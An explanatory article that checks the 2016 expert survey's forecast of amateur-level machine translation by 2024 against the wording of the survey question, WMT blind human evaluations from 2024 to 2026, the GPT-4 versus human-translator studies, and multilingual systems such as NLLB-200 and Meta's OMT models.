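# Did machine translation reach the level that AI researchers forecast for 2024?

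## What the 2016 survey asked and where the date 2024 comes from

The 2024 date comes from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which produced one of the better documented forecasts about machine translation. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that software would reach a certain level of translation by 2024. That year is over, so we can now compare the forecast with what happened. The comparison depends heavily on which level the researchers had in mind, and the usual one-line summary of their answer leaves that out.

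The forecast comes from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran with three academic collaborators. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and that 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to take part. Those who replied had fewer citations on average than a random sample of those who did not (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field. Neither measure predicted forecasts on the survey's main question, about machines that beat humans at every task, so these differences probably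 matter little here.

The survey also asked about 32 narrower "milestones", such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a school essay. Each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random. The translation question went to 42 people, and a specialist in robot control was as likely to get it as someone who built translation systems.

### The wording

For the translation milestone, the survey asked when AI would translate "about as good as" a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". The software had to do this "for most types of text" and "for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

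"About as good" means roughly equal, so software would pass if it did slightly worse than the person on some texts and slightly better on others.

The person in the comparison is fluent in both languages but has no training in translation. Such a person is easy to underrate, because they understand the original and can write naturally in the other language. They have not been taught how to keep terminology consistent over forty pages, or what a contract has to sound like in the target language. One example is a bilingual employee whose manager asks for a quick translation of a supplier's letter. These people vary a good deal in skill, and the survey did not specify how good a typical one is.

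Because the question asked only about "most types of text", software could translate poetry badly and still qualify if it handled most of what people write. The survey did not list the types or specify whether to count each one once or weight it by how much of it exists. A respondent thinking of emails and news articles would have been forecasting an easier task than one thinking of novels, patents and court judgments.

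The language condition is even looser. Nobody drew up a list of popular languages, and it is unclear from the phrase whether translation into and out of English is enough or whether Czech to Arabic has to work too. Czech, one of the named examples, has only around ten million speakers, so "popular" has to include languages much smaller than the few largest. But "most popular languages" cannot sensibly mean most of the world's several thousand languages, since most of those have few speakers.

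### From 42 sets of answers to one date

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw numbers. Half the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks in how many years an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Their median answers for translation were 3, 7 and 15 years. The other half answered in the fixed-years framing, which asks how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their medians were 50%, 65% and 94.5%. (The 2017 paper gives the middle interval as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

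Counting from 2016, the first group gave the milestone a 50% chance by 2023, and the second group gave it a 50% chance by 2026. Their longer-range forecasts differed much more. The first group thought the milestone 90% likely by 2031, while the second thought it only 65% likely by 2036. The two sets of questions are logically equivalent, since both pick out points on the same curve of probability against time, and respondents received one set or the other at random. Yet AI Impacts found that people asked about fixed years gave later forecasts across most of the survey. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence about which framing produces better forecasts, so they averaged over both.

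To do that, they first fitted a full curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times in which the probability density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). The number *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, they chose the *k* and *θ* that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. For example, someone who gave the median answers of 3, 7 and 15 years would get a curve with *k* of about 2.6 and *θ* of about 3 years, which passes close to all three points.

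Then they averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone within *t* years, the pooled forecast is

(*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*₄₂(*t*)) / 42.

This average reaches 50% at 8 years, which is the middle of 2024 when counted from May or June 2016.

The procedure averages respondents' probabilities, not their dates. If one respondent thinks the milestone is 90% likely by mid-2024 and another thinks it is 10% likely, the average is 50%, although neither gave that figure. The average can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. It also comes from only about twenty people in each framing. A 50% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2024 still leaves a 50% chance that it is reached later or never.

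Pooling the responses differently might have moved the date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) built a single curve from the median of the respondents' shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers, on the grounds that this is less sensitive to outliers and that earlier research had found it more accurate. The choice of method can shift a forecast by years. For the milestone of beating professional game testers at every Atari game, the 2017 paper's averaging gave 8.8 years, or early 2025, whereas Zhang and colleagues got late 2033 from the 2016 responses. The plain medians for that item were ten years in both framings, which is much closer to the 2017 paper's result. For translation, the plain medians were 7 and 10 years, on either side of the 2017 paper's 8. So 2024 looks like a fair summary of what these 42 people expected, give or take a couple of years.

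### What "feasible" adds

Respondents forecast when the task would become feasible, not when a product would be released. The survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-funded and most talented labs could build the system in "less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

This means the forecast could be right even if no lab had built such a system by mid-2024, or had ever tried to. If the milestone became feasible exactly on schedule, in mid-2024, a lab that began work then might not have shown a working system until mid-2025. A system that meets the description by mid-2024 proves that the task was feasible by then, and so does one that appears within the following year, if its makers needed less than a year to build it. The absence of such a system at the end of 2024 is only weak evidence that the task was not feasible by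 mid-2024.

Zhang and colleagues saw the difficulty when they ran a similar survey in 2019, so they asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which outsiders can check more easily. This standard is harder to meet, because someone has to want to build the system as well as be able to. For translation, the two standards probably give similar dates. Large technology companies had offered free translation to the public for years before 2016 and had strong commercial reasons to use whatever worked, so they are unlikely to have waited long to build what they could. The one-year allowance still matters for evidence from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

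### The item and the headline

Most readers will know the forecast from the abstract of the 2017 paper, where Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers predict AI will "outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years" and listed "translating languages (by 2024)" first.

The abstract's wording is stronger than the question's. It replaces "about as good as" with "outperform" and the unskilled bilingual with "humans", which a reader could easily take to mean professional translators. It also turns an even chance into a flat prediction and omits the conditions about feasibility, text types and popular languages. Some of this is ordinary compression, since an abstract has to be short. The caption to the paper's main chart of milestones is harder to excuse. It describes every milestone as a matter of reaching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance", although the chart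 labels the translation milestone "Translate (vs. amateur human)". The full wording appears in a table near the end of the supplement. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues left the abstract's claim about translation unchanged in *Viewpoint*, the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2018.

At least one publication drew on the table. Slator, which covers the translation industry, quoted the question in full and gave 2024 as the year for "(amateur) translation".

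Both labels refer to the same question, which has always been about a fluent amateur. The survey had no second question about professionals for the abstract to draw on. AI Impacts asked about the milestones again in 2022 and 2023, and in their 2025 report on those surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues label the item "Translate text (vs. fluent amateur)". In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues explain that the 32 task questions had received only minor edits since 2016.

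The survey's questions about jobs also left out translators. They covered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and asked when machines would do each "better and more cheaply than human workers", according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. If translators had been included, the answer would very likely have been later than 2024. In its notes on the results, AI Impacts warns against confusing a narrow task with the occupation that sounds like it. For example, a "math researcher" should be harder to replace than "math research" is to automate. Similarly, besides translating passages of text, a working translator asks the client about ambiguous phrases and takes responsibility for the result.

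Two of the other 31 milestones also concern translation. One was to translate a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts could, using only a single document written in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. This is the only translation milestone that mentions experts, but the task is closer to decipherment than to ordinary translation. The pooled answer was 16.6 years, or about the start of 2033. The other was to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films, for which the answer was 10 years, or 2026. Both dates fall after 2024, so these milestones don't bear on whether the 2024 forecast came true.

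So there are two different standards. The amateur bar is the level of a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, which is the level described to the 42 respondents. The professional bar is the level of a trained, working translator, which a reader might infer from the abstract but which no question in the survey set for everyday translation. Whether the forecast was right depends only on the amateur bar, but much of the available evidence is about the professional bar, because researchers who compare machine output with human work usually hire professionals to produce the human translations. If professionals translate better than untrained bilinguals, as one would expect, software that matches professionals has also cleared the amateur bar. Software that falls short of professionals may or may not have cleared it, depending on how far short it falls and how much worse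 an amateur would have done with the same text.

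## Blind comparisons with human translators in widely spoken languages

Researchers compare software with human translators by giving both the same text and asking bilingual judges to rate the translations without knowing which are human. The results depend a good deal on who translates, who judges and how much of the text the judges can see.

Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the field's yearly contest, which tests systems on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 round. The organizers bought translations from professional agencies and gave these human references to the judges as one more entry among the machine translations. Most of the judges were professional translators or linguists, though the Czech group also included researchers and students. They saw whole paragraphs in order, up to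 ten segments per document, so they could catch errors that don't show in a single sentence, such as a "she" that refers to a man mentioned two lines earlier.

WMT uses two marking schemes. In the older one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a judge highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. Under the weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. Suppose a company asks a customer in a letter to return a form within 30 days. One translation has "after 30 days" (major, 5), an overly casual form of address (minor, 1) and a misplaced comma (0.1), so it scores 6.1. Another has the right deadline but two clumsy phrases (minor, 1 each), so it scores 2, which is the better score. A system's score is its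 average over all segments, and WMT prints it with a minus sign so that higher is better.

In the newer scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), judges highlight errors and mark each as minor or major, without sorting them into categories. They then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. The highlighting is meant to make them base the score on the errors they found.

Researchers usually hire professionals to produce the human translations, partly because they can also use those translations for automatic scoring. Many automatic metrics, the programs that score translations without a human judge, compare them with a human reference, and researchers want that reference to be of professional quality. Most of these studies therefore provide only indirect evidence of whether machines match amateur translators.

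### Translators graded by experience

Comparisons with untrained bilinguals are hard to find. The closest substitute is *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which grouped its human translators by experience. The study had eight tasks of 200 sentences each. Six covered both directions between Chinese and English, English and Russian, and Chinese and Hindi. The other two were technology and biomedical texts, translated from Chinese into English. Junior, medium and senior translators worked without machine help, though the team could not find juniors for Chinese and Hindi. For each task, two experts marked the errors blind, and two more checked their marks.

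GPT-4 made slightly more errors in total than the junior translators and considerably more than the medium and senior ones. It was more fluent than the juniors but less accurate, and it was weak on names. For example, it translated the name of a Chinese company word by word as "Giant Network Group". The company calls itself Giant Interactive Group, which a person could have found by looking it up. The humans sometimes read too much into a sentence, as when one took a sports player "entering his 2nd year" to be two years old.

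The junior translators had more training than the person in the survey question. According to the later version of the study, *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), a junior might be a graduate student of the target language with one or two years in the industry. If GPT-4 was nearly as good as these translators, it had probably reached the amateur level for Chinese–English and English–Russian. The tested version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023, more than six months before the forecast's date.

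There are two reasons for caution. The judges compared single sentences, which probably favors software because it hides inconsistencies between sentences. And GPT-4 did badly between Chinese and Hindi, where it was worse than both the human translators and SeamlessM4T, a dedicated translation model from Meta. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so it surely counts as a popular language. But the problem may be its pairing with Chinese, because several systems beat the human reference from English into Hindi at WMT later that year.

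Even the comparison with professionals was closer than the totals suggest. In a smaller trial, Yan and colleagues showed six experts 40 pairs of translations from Chinese into English, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional. On average the experts preferred GPT-4's version in 15.5 of the 40 pairs, but they often disagreed about which was better. Only one of the six preferred the human versions by a statistically significant margin.

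### Earlier claims of parity

Claims that software had caught up with professional translators go back to 2018, when Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced "human parity" on Chinese-to-English news. Yan and colleagues recount that critics objected to the choice of judges, to source texts that were unsuitable or too easy, and to the narrowness of the test. In 2020 a team led from Charles University in Prague made a more limited claim for English-to-Czech news, that its system kept the meaning better than a professional agency did but was less fluent. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators re-mark output from WMT's 2020 contest, and they rated the human translations clearly better. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) gives the scores. Into German, two human translations had average penalties of 0.75 and 0.91, against 2.02 for the best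 system. From Chinese into English, the humans had 3.43 and 3.62 and the best system 5.03. The contest's original judges, many of them crowd workers, had found a much less clear difference between people and software.

### The contest results from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 most of the gap between machine and human translation had closed. Kocmi and colleagues tested eleven language directions. A machine entry clearly beat the human reference in three (English into Chinese, Hindi and Ukrainian), and the human reference shared the top group with at least one system in four more. The human reference came first alone in the other four, leading by 0.1 points in Russian, 0.7 in Japanese, 1.9 in Spanish and 8.8 in Icelandic, which has only a few hundred thousand speakers.

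The table shows these results alongside those for 2025 from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). It leaves out languages with few speakers or little training data. Negative numbers are MQM penalties, and the rest are ESA scores out of 100. "Level" means that the human and the best system were in the same statistical group.

| Direction | Human, 2024 | Best system, 2024 | Human, 2025 | Best system, 2025 |
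|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Czech | 92.9 | 91.6, Unbabel-Tower70B (level) | 84.5 | 88.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English→Chinese | 89.4 | 89.6, GPT-4 | 82.1 | 88.4, Algharb |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | – | – | 78.5 | 77.0, GPT-4.1 |
| English→Spanish | 95.3 | 93.4, Dubformer | – | – |
| English→Hindi | 88.5 | 91.3, TranssionMT | – | – |
| English→Russian | 89.2 | 89.1, Dubformer | 70.5 | 83.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
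| English→Japanese | 91.8 | 91.1, ONLINE-B | 89.2 | 85.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English→Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 90.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English→German | −2.0 and −2.5 | −1.6, GPT-4 (level) | – | – |
| English→Korean | – | – | −1.9 | −2.5, Shy-hunyuan-MT (level) |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 92.7 | 93.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (level) | 90.1 | 92.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Czech→German | – | – | 82.8 | 90.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
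| Japanese→Chinese | −1.5 | −1.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (level) | −3.5 | −4.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Scores from the two years are not comparable, because the organizers deliberately picked harder news, speech and social media texts in 2025.

Many of the 2024 differences are tiny. GPT-4 won in Chinese by 0.2 points out of 100, and its lead in German amounts to less than one minor error per segment. This hardly matters for the comparison with amateurs, because an untrained bilingual would have to be very nearly as good as a competent professional to beat software that comes within a point or two of one. The timing also fits the forecast, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was in the top group of machine entries in nine of the eleven directions, came out in June 2024.

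This argument is weakest in assuming that the human translators were competent. In 2024 the organizers checked the references automatically before the judges saw them, and the Hindi and Russian ones did worst. The Russian agency improved its translation. The Hindi agency insisted that its translation was flawless, but the judges later put it in the third group. In 2025 the Russian reference again got the lowest automatic score of those checked, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13-point win may be due as much to a poor human translation as to a good machine one. Kocmi and colleagues also note that WMT's references do not necessarily get the rounds of editing that a published or sworn translation would.

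The ranking can depend on the marking scheme too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the MQM marks from WMT's contests and found the human reference in first place for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. In one of those three, English to Spanish, the human ranked eighth of 15 under MQM but first under ESA. Neither ranking need be wrong, because the best Spanish system had an average penalty of only 0.12, or about one minor error in every eight segments, and with so few errors a few arguable marks can reorder the whole list.

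In 2025 software was level with or ahead of the human reference in ten of the 15 directions that had one. The human won outright from English into Japanese, Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic, and from Japanese into Chinese. The table does not show steady progress. From English into Japanese, the best system was less than a point behind the human in 2024, but a newer system was more than three points behind on harder texts a year later.

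The contest had changed somewhat by 2026. WMT (2026) planned to have judges assess translations side by side, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the language pairs had no human reference. Some of the human entries were translated from scratch, and others were machine output that a person had corrected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an AI judge. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those from scratch averaged 13.3, around the middle of the table. An AI judge may give better ranks to translations that stay close to the original, as corrected machine output tends to, so this ranking is much weaker evidence than the human judgments of 2024 and 2025.

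### Czech, Chinese and Arabic

These are the three languages that the survey question mentioned by name.

The results for Czech are the most straightforward. In 2024, the human reference scored highest for translation from English into Czech, but two systems, Unbabel-Tower70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were in the same group. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT were clearly ahead of the human translation, and DeepSeek-V3 was level with it. The 2024 result is more reliable because it rests on 20 judges, while Kocmi and colleagues list only one for 2025. For translations from Czech, software matched the human translation into Ukrainian in 2024, and eight systems ranked above the human translation into German in 2025.

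Chinese has the most evidence. In late 2023, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed close to the level of junior translators. At WMT, it scored slightly above the professional reference translation in 2024, and in 2025 ten systems ranked above the reference, most of them by a clear margin. The 39 judges in 2025 agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23 on the segments that all of them marked, but averaging across that many judges should remove much of the noise.

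The 2024 contest did not include Arabic, and the 2025 contest included only the Egyptian dialect. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, against 78.5 for the human translator, and Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, scored 74.0. The scores drop quickly after these two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall that year, scored 60.6, and the judges gave less than 4 to nine of the 18 systems they marked.

These systems scored so low because, as Kocmi and colleagues explain, they tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in newspapers and official documents, when the task called for Egyptian. If the survey's "Arabic" means the written standard, as most respondents probably assumed, the Egyptian test is harder than the milestone required and is weak evidence of how well software translates ordinary Arabic documents. If it includes the dialects that people speak and text in, software was still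 not reliable in mid-2025, although the best system was close to a professional. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, just within the extra year that the survey's definition of "feasible" allows. An untrained speaker of Egyptian Arabic would at least have used the right dialect, and so would probably have beaten most of the other systems.

### Types of text

The milestone covered "most types of text", and there is less evidence on that part. WMT chooses texts that judges can follow without specialist knowledge, which excludes much of what translators are paid to translate.

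In the eight directions from English that used ESA in 2024, the best score for each type of text averaged 93.8 for news, 93.6 for fiction, 93.0 for social media and 90.0 for speech. These are the best scores by any entry, human or machine, so they indicate how hard each type of text was, not whether humans or machines translated it better. Speech probably scored lower more because of transcription errors than because it was harder to translate. The speech texts were automatic transcripts of YouTube videos, and the judges checked the translations against the videos. The survey question was about text, and translators working from a clean text don't face this problem.

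Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated general news from Chinese into English worse than all three grades of human translator. They suspect this was because the translators could look up recent names and events and GPT-4 could not. On technology texts, GPT-4 was close to the medium-grade translators.

The 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian test is probably the one that best resembles what people ask of a bilingual friend. Besides news and school exercises, it used text that people had typed or dictated into a translation app, including personal messages and official correspondence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.0, and the professional reference translation scored 92.7.

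WMT also compares systems with professional translators on literary prose. In 2024 the English material came from four stories on a fan fiction site, totaling about 8,000 words. In 2025 it was two chapters of one amateur story, and the Japanese material was two short stories from 1938 and 1942. Fiction got the highest scores of any type of material in 2025, with top scores of 98.3 into Chinese and 96.1 into Czech, though the organizers had not filtered it for difficulty as they had the news. Into Italian, which had no human entry, the best system scored 87.0 on fiction and 71.9 on speech.

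A count of errors is a poor measure of literary translation, because a translation without mistakes can still lose the author's voice. In a follow-up that tried to allow for this, a researcher with experience as a translator re-marked 40 documents from the 2025 English-to-Serbian test, covering fiction and the three other text types, and gave credit for especially natural and idiomatic passages. About 4.2% of the words in the human translation earned that credit, against roughly 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% or less for several other systems. Gemini still scored higher than the human overall because it made fewer errors. This is one person's view of one language, and it doesn't show that software can translate a good novel well. But the amateur bar for a novel is not high either, since someone who has never translated anything would probably lose much of the author's voice too.

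The medical evidence is narrower. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the same three grades of professional on 200 sentences of biomedical news, translated from Chinese into English. GPT-4 was about level with the medium translators, with slightly more errors in names and terms and fewer errors of other kinds. This is some evidence that it meets the amateur bar, since an untrained bilingual would struggle with the terminology. But the instructions that come with a drug are different from news about it, because one wrong dose can matter more than every other error on the page, and an average error count doesn't capture that.

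Machine translation seems to do worst on legal text. For the 2024 contest, Mukherjee and colleagues built an English-to-Hindi test that included legal, technical and poetic writing. Kocmi and colleagues report that all 16 systems struggled with the archaic style of the legal and technical passages. Their summary includes no human scores for those passages, so it is unclear whether an untrained bilingual would have translated the legal ones better.

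## Tests across many languages, including those with little training data

At WMT, human judges have compared software with professional translators in fewer than twenty target languages, most of which have plenty of training text. The milestone covers "most popular languages", so whether the forecast was right also depends on how well software translates the other languages and how many of them count as popular.

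### Which languages are popular

By Ethnologue's count for 2026, 38 languages have at least 50 million speakers, including people who speak them as a second language. Some of these languages have surprisingly little text for software to learn from. Bengali has 274 million speakers and French has 334 million, but much less of the web is in Bengali. Other examples are Urdu (246 million), Nigerian Pidgin (121 million, almost as many as Japanese), Swahili (95 million), Hausa (94 million), Amharic (78 million) and Yoruba (53 million).

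These languages differ in how much text is available. Researchers often call a language low-resource if they have fewer than a million of its sentences paired with translations. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) places Swahili above that threshold, in a middle group with 1 million to 50 million pairs, and Bengali and Urdu very likely have at least 1 million each. The review *Exploring the evolution and future prospects of Amharic to English machine translation* still classifies Amharic as low-resource. Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin are among 20 languages that Alastruey and colleagues, who work at Meta, singled out because their newest model handled them badly.

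Here is a rough sort of the 38 languages, leaving out English, which ranks first.

| Rank by speakers | Plenty of training text | Less text, or mainly spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, standard Arabic, French, Portuguese, Indonesian | Bengali, Urdu |
| 11–20 | Russian, German, Japanese, Vietnamese | Nigerian Pidgin, Egyptian Arabic, Marathi, Telugu, Swahili, Hausa |
| 21–38 | Turkish, Persian, Korean, Thai, Italian | Western Punjabi, Tagalog, Tamil, Cantonese, Wu Chinese, Amharic, Javanese, Gujarati, Kannada, Levantine Arabic, Sudanese Arabic, Yoruba, Bhojpuri |

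If "popular" means the top ten, seven of the nine languages besides English have plenty of text, so the forecast could come true even if software failed in Bengali and Urdu. In the top 20 the count is 11 of 19, which is still a majority. A top 50 would be different. Only 16 of the 37 languages in the table are well supplied, and the dozen that complete the top 50 are probably a similar mix, so software would have to do well in some of the lower-resource ones too. (Leaving out the five regional forms of Arabic and Chinese, whose speakers mostly write the standard language, gives an even split of 16 to 16.)

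This assumes that "most popular languages" means a majority of the popular ones. That is the natural reading after "most types of text", but the phrase could also mean the languages that are most popular. All of those would then have to pass, and a failure in Bengali alone could make the forecast wrong.

The survey's designers gave Czech as an example, though, so they may have meant languages that people often need translated rather than those with the most speakers. That reading would favor European and East Asian languages and make the right-hand column matter much less.

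### How No Language Left Behind works

Meta's NLLB-200 is the best-documented attempt to cover many languages at once. It is a free model for 200 languages, three quarters of which have little training data. Meta first described it in a long report, *No Language Left Behind* (2022). *Nature* published a shorter account, *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* by Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, in 2024, the year the forecast was for.

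The team first trained a classifier to identify the language of web text. In the 2022 report's tests, the classifier recognized only 63% of sentences in Kamba, a Kenyan language, and about 30% of the sentences it labeled Indonesian were in another language.

Next they had to find translations among sentences that nobody had paired. They used encoders, programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. Starting from an encoder for 93 languages, they trained others, covering 148 languages, to imitate it. To decide whether sentences *x* and *y* were translations, they computed

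score(*x*, *y*) = cos(*x*, *y*) / *m*,

where cos measures how similar two lists are, and *m* is the average similarity of *x* and *y* to their four nearest neighbors each in the other language. A score of about 1.06 worked best as the cutoff. Suppose two sentences have a similarity of 0.90. If their neighbors average 0.80, the score is 1.125 and the pair stays. If the neighbors average 0.88, the score is 1.02 and the pair goes, because several other sentences fit almost as well. This mining produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs.

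All 200 languages share one model so that a language with little text can benefit from a related one with more, but unrelated languages can interfere with each other. To reduce this interference, the team replaced the single network in some layers with several "experts". A small gating network sends each word or part of a word to two of them. Related languages ended up using similar experts in the model's last layers, although nobody had assigned languages to experts. The model also tended to memorize the training examples for language pairs with little data, so the team introduced those pairs late in training.

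For testing, they built FLORES-200, which has human translations of the same sentences in every language, so researchers can test any of about 40,000 translation directions. The sentences come from English Wikinews, Wikijunior (books for children) and Wikivoyage (travel guides).

The main result was a 44% gain over the best earlier system, with the average score across 101 languages rising from 16.7 to 24.0. The scores use a version of BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Nearly all the translation directions in the average exclude English. The gains were smaller for translation into English (24%, from 33.2 to 41.2) and out of English (28%, from 26.6 to 34.0).

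Costa-jussà and colleagues also had people rate translations in 55 directions, 27 of them out of English and 8 into it. The raters used XSTS, a five-point scale for how well a translation preserves meaning, on which 3 is the threshold for acceptable. The team took the median rating for each sentence and averaged these medians. Every rater also scored a common set of English sentences so the team could correct for harsh and generous raters. The average across directions was 4.26, and 38 of the 55 directions scored above 4 and 52 above 3.

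The 44% improvement doesn't show how close the model is to a bilingual person, because it compares one machine with another, and a large improvement on a poor system may still leave a mediocre one. The XSTS ratings are more useful, and a 4.26 from a model released two years before the forecast's date is encouraging. But XSTS ratings depend more on meaning than on fluency, so a stilted translation can score well, whereas an untrained bilingual can usually write naturally. The team also didn't ask untrained bilinguals to translate the same sentences, so nobody knows what they would have scored, though it could easily be less than 5.

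### Language models and dedicated systems

By 2024, general language models matched dedicated translation systems in well-resourced languages but not in the rest. Alastruey and colleagues compared the dedicated system NLLB-200 with Llama 3 70B, an open language model that Meta released that year, on an updated version of FLORES. They used chrF++, a metric that counts shared sequences of letters and words. The score is 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. The two models scored within a point of each other when translating between English and high-resource languages. NLLB-200 led for mid-resource languages, by 55.3 to 49.8 into English and 44.3 to 37.9 out of it.

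The next table has their results on BOUQuET, a newer test set from Meta. "High" means more than 50 million sentence pairs, "middle" 1 million to 50 million, and "low" 40,000 to 1 million.

| System | Into English: high | Middle | Low | Out of English: high | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (2022) | 61.5 | 52.4 | 32.1 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 65.3 | 51.3 | 34.8 | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 |
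| GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 64.6 | 49.9 | 33.6 | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 |
| OMT-NLLB (2026) | 64.0 | 56.1 | 37.4 | 61.1 | 47.6 | 27.3 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B (2026) | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 |

The middle columns matter most for the forecast because they include Swahili and probably many other widely spoken languages. Progress on these languages has been slow. Meta's OMT models, which cover 1,600 languages, scored up to 3.7 points higher than NLLB-200 when translating into English, but less than one point higher when translating from English. Google's TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma 3 specialized for translation, came out in 2026 and scored 50.9 and 42.0, below the four-year-old NLLB-200 in both directions.

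These scores are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what was feasible, for two reasons. ChrF++ gives higher scores to translations that use the reference's wording, which may count against language models because they tend to translate less literally. More importantly, the comparison includes only open models, while the survey question was about what one of the best-resourced labs could build. Those labs had stronger closed models in 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.

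Human ratings show the same difference between directions. Alastruey and colleagues compared OMT-LLaMA with the strongest open competing model in 57 directions, using a revised version of XSTS. OMT-LLaMA averaged 2.99 and the competing model 1.61 when translating from better-resourced languages into low-resource ones, defined here as those with under a million pairs. In the opposite direction, they scored 3.26 and 2.69. OMT-LLaMA reached 4.03 between better-resourced languages, about the level the team calls "really good".

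Many of these languages, such as Tzotzil in Mexico, have far too few speakers to count as popular by any definition. The team also made an estimate that is more informative about the larger languages, by converting automatic scores on Bible translations into approximate human ratings. By this estimate, NLLB-200 and the newer models could each translate about 130 languages into English at 3.5 or better. If those 130 include most of the top 50, as seems likely, software could already translate the gist of most popular languages into English in 2022, though translating from English into those languages is harder.

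Some of the remaining gap comes from lack of effort. Alastruey and colleagues trained OMT-LLaMA further on the 20 hard languages that include Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and let it look up similar sentences as it translated. Its chrF++ score rose from 29.9 to 36.7 for translation into English and from 24.1 to 29.3 for translation out of English. A lab trying to pass the milestone could have done the same for each popular language with a better model.

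WMT provides a few blind comparisons. In 2025, judges marked translations from English into Icelandic, where the human translator won, and into Bhojpuri, which has 53 million speakers in India and Nepal, and Maasai, which has far fewer. According to Kocmi and colleagues, software at least matched the human reference in both Bhojpuri and Maasai. The references may have been poor, though, because proficient translators for languages like these are hard to find, as Alastruey and colleagues point out. The 2025 contest also covered Bengali, Marathi, Kannada and other large languages, but only with automatic scores. The new pairs in Kocmi's (2026) announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, include English to Indonesian and Czech to Vietnamese, both into widely spoken languages. The other six new pairs from English are into languages with fewer than 50 million speakers, such as Kazakh and Ladin.

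The amateur standard may be lower in some languages, because many fluent speakers seldom write them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports how its evaluators rated their own skills out of 5. The Hausa group averaged 4.5 for speaking but 3.5 for writing. For Fongbe, a language of Benin, the averages were 4.6 and 2.0. The two groups had only 13 people in total, but software that writes awkward Fongbe may be measured against bilinguals who themselves find the language hard to write.

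### How far to trust the scores

Automatic metrics are least reliable for lower-resource languages, where this question depends on them most, because the better metrics are trained on human ratings and few such ratings exist for those languages. Alastruey and colleagues found that these metrics could give credit to a translation in the wrong language, so the researchers had to combine the metrics with a language classifier. They also acknowledge that none of their metrics can properly measure grammar or naturalness in languages with little data.

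Automatic metrics can be misleading even for a widely spoken language. For Egyptian Arabic, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 tenth by automatic scores. Human judges later gave GPT-4.1 the highest score of any machine translation system.

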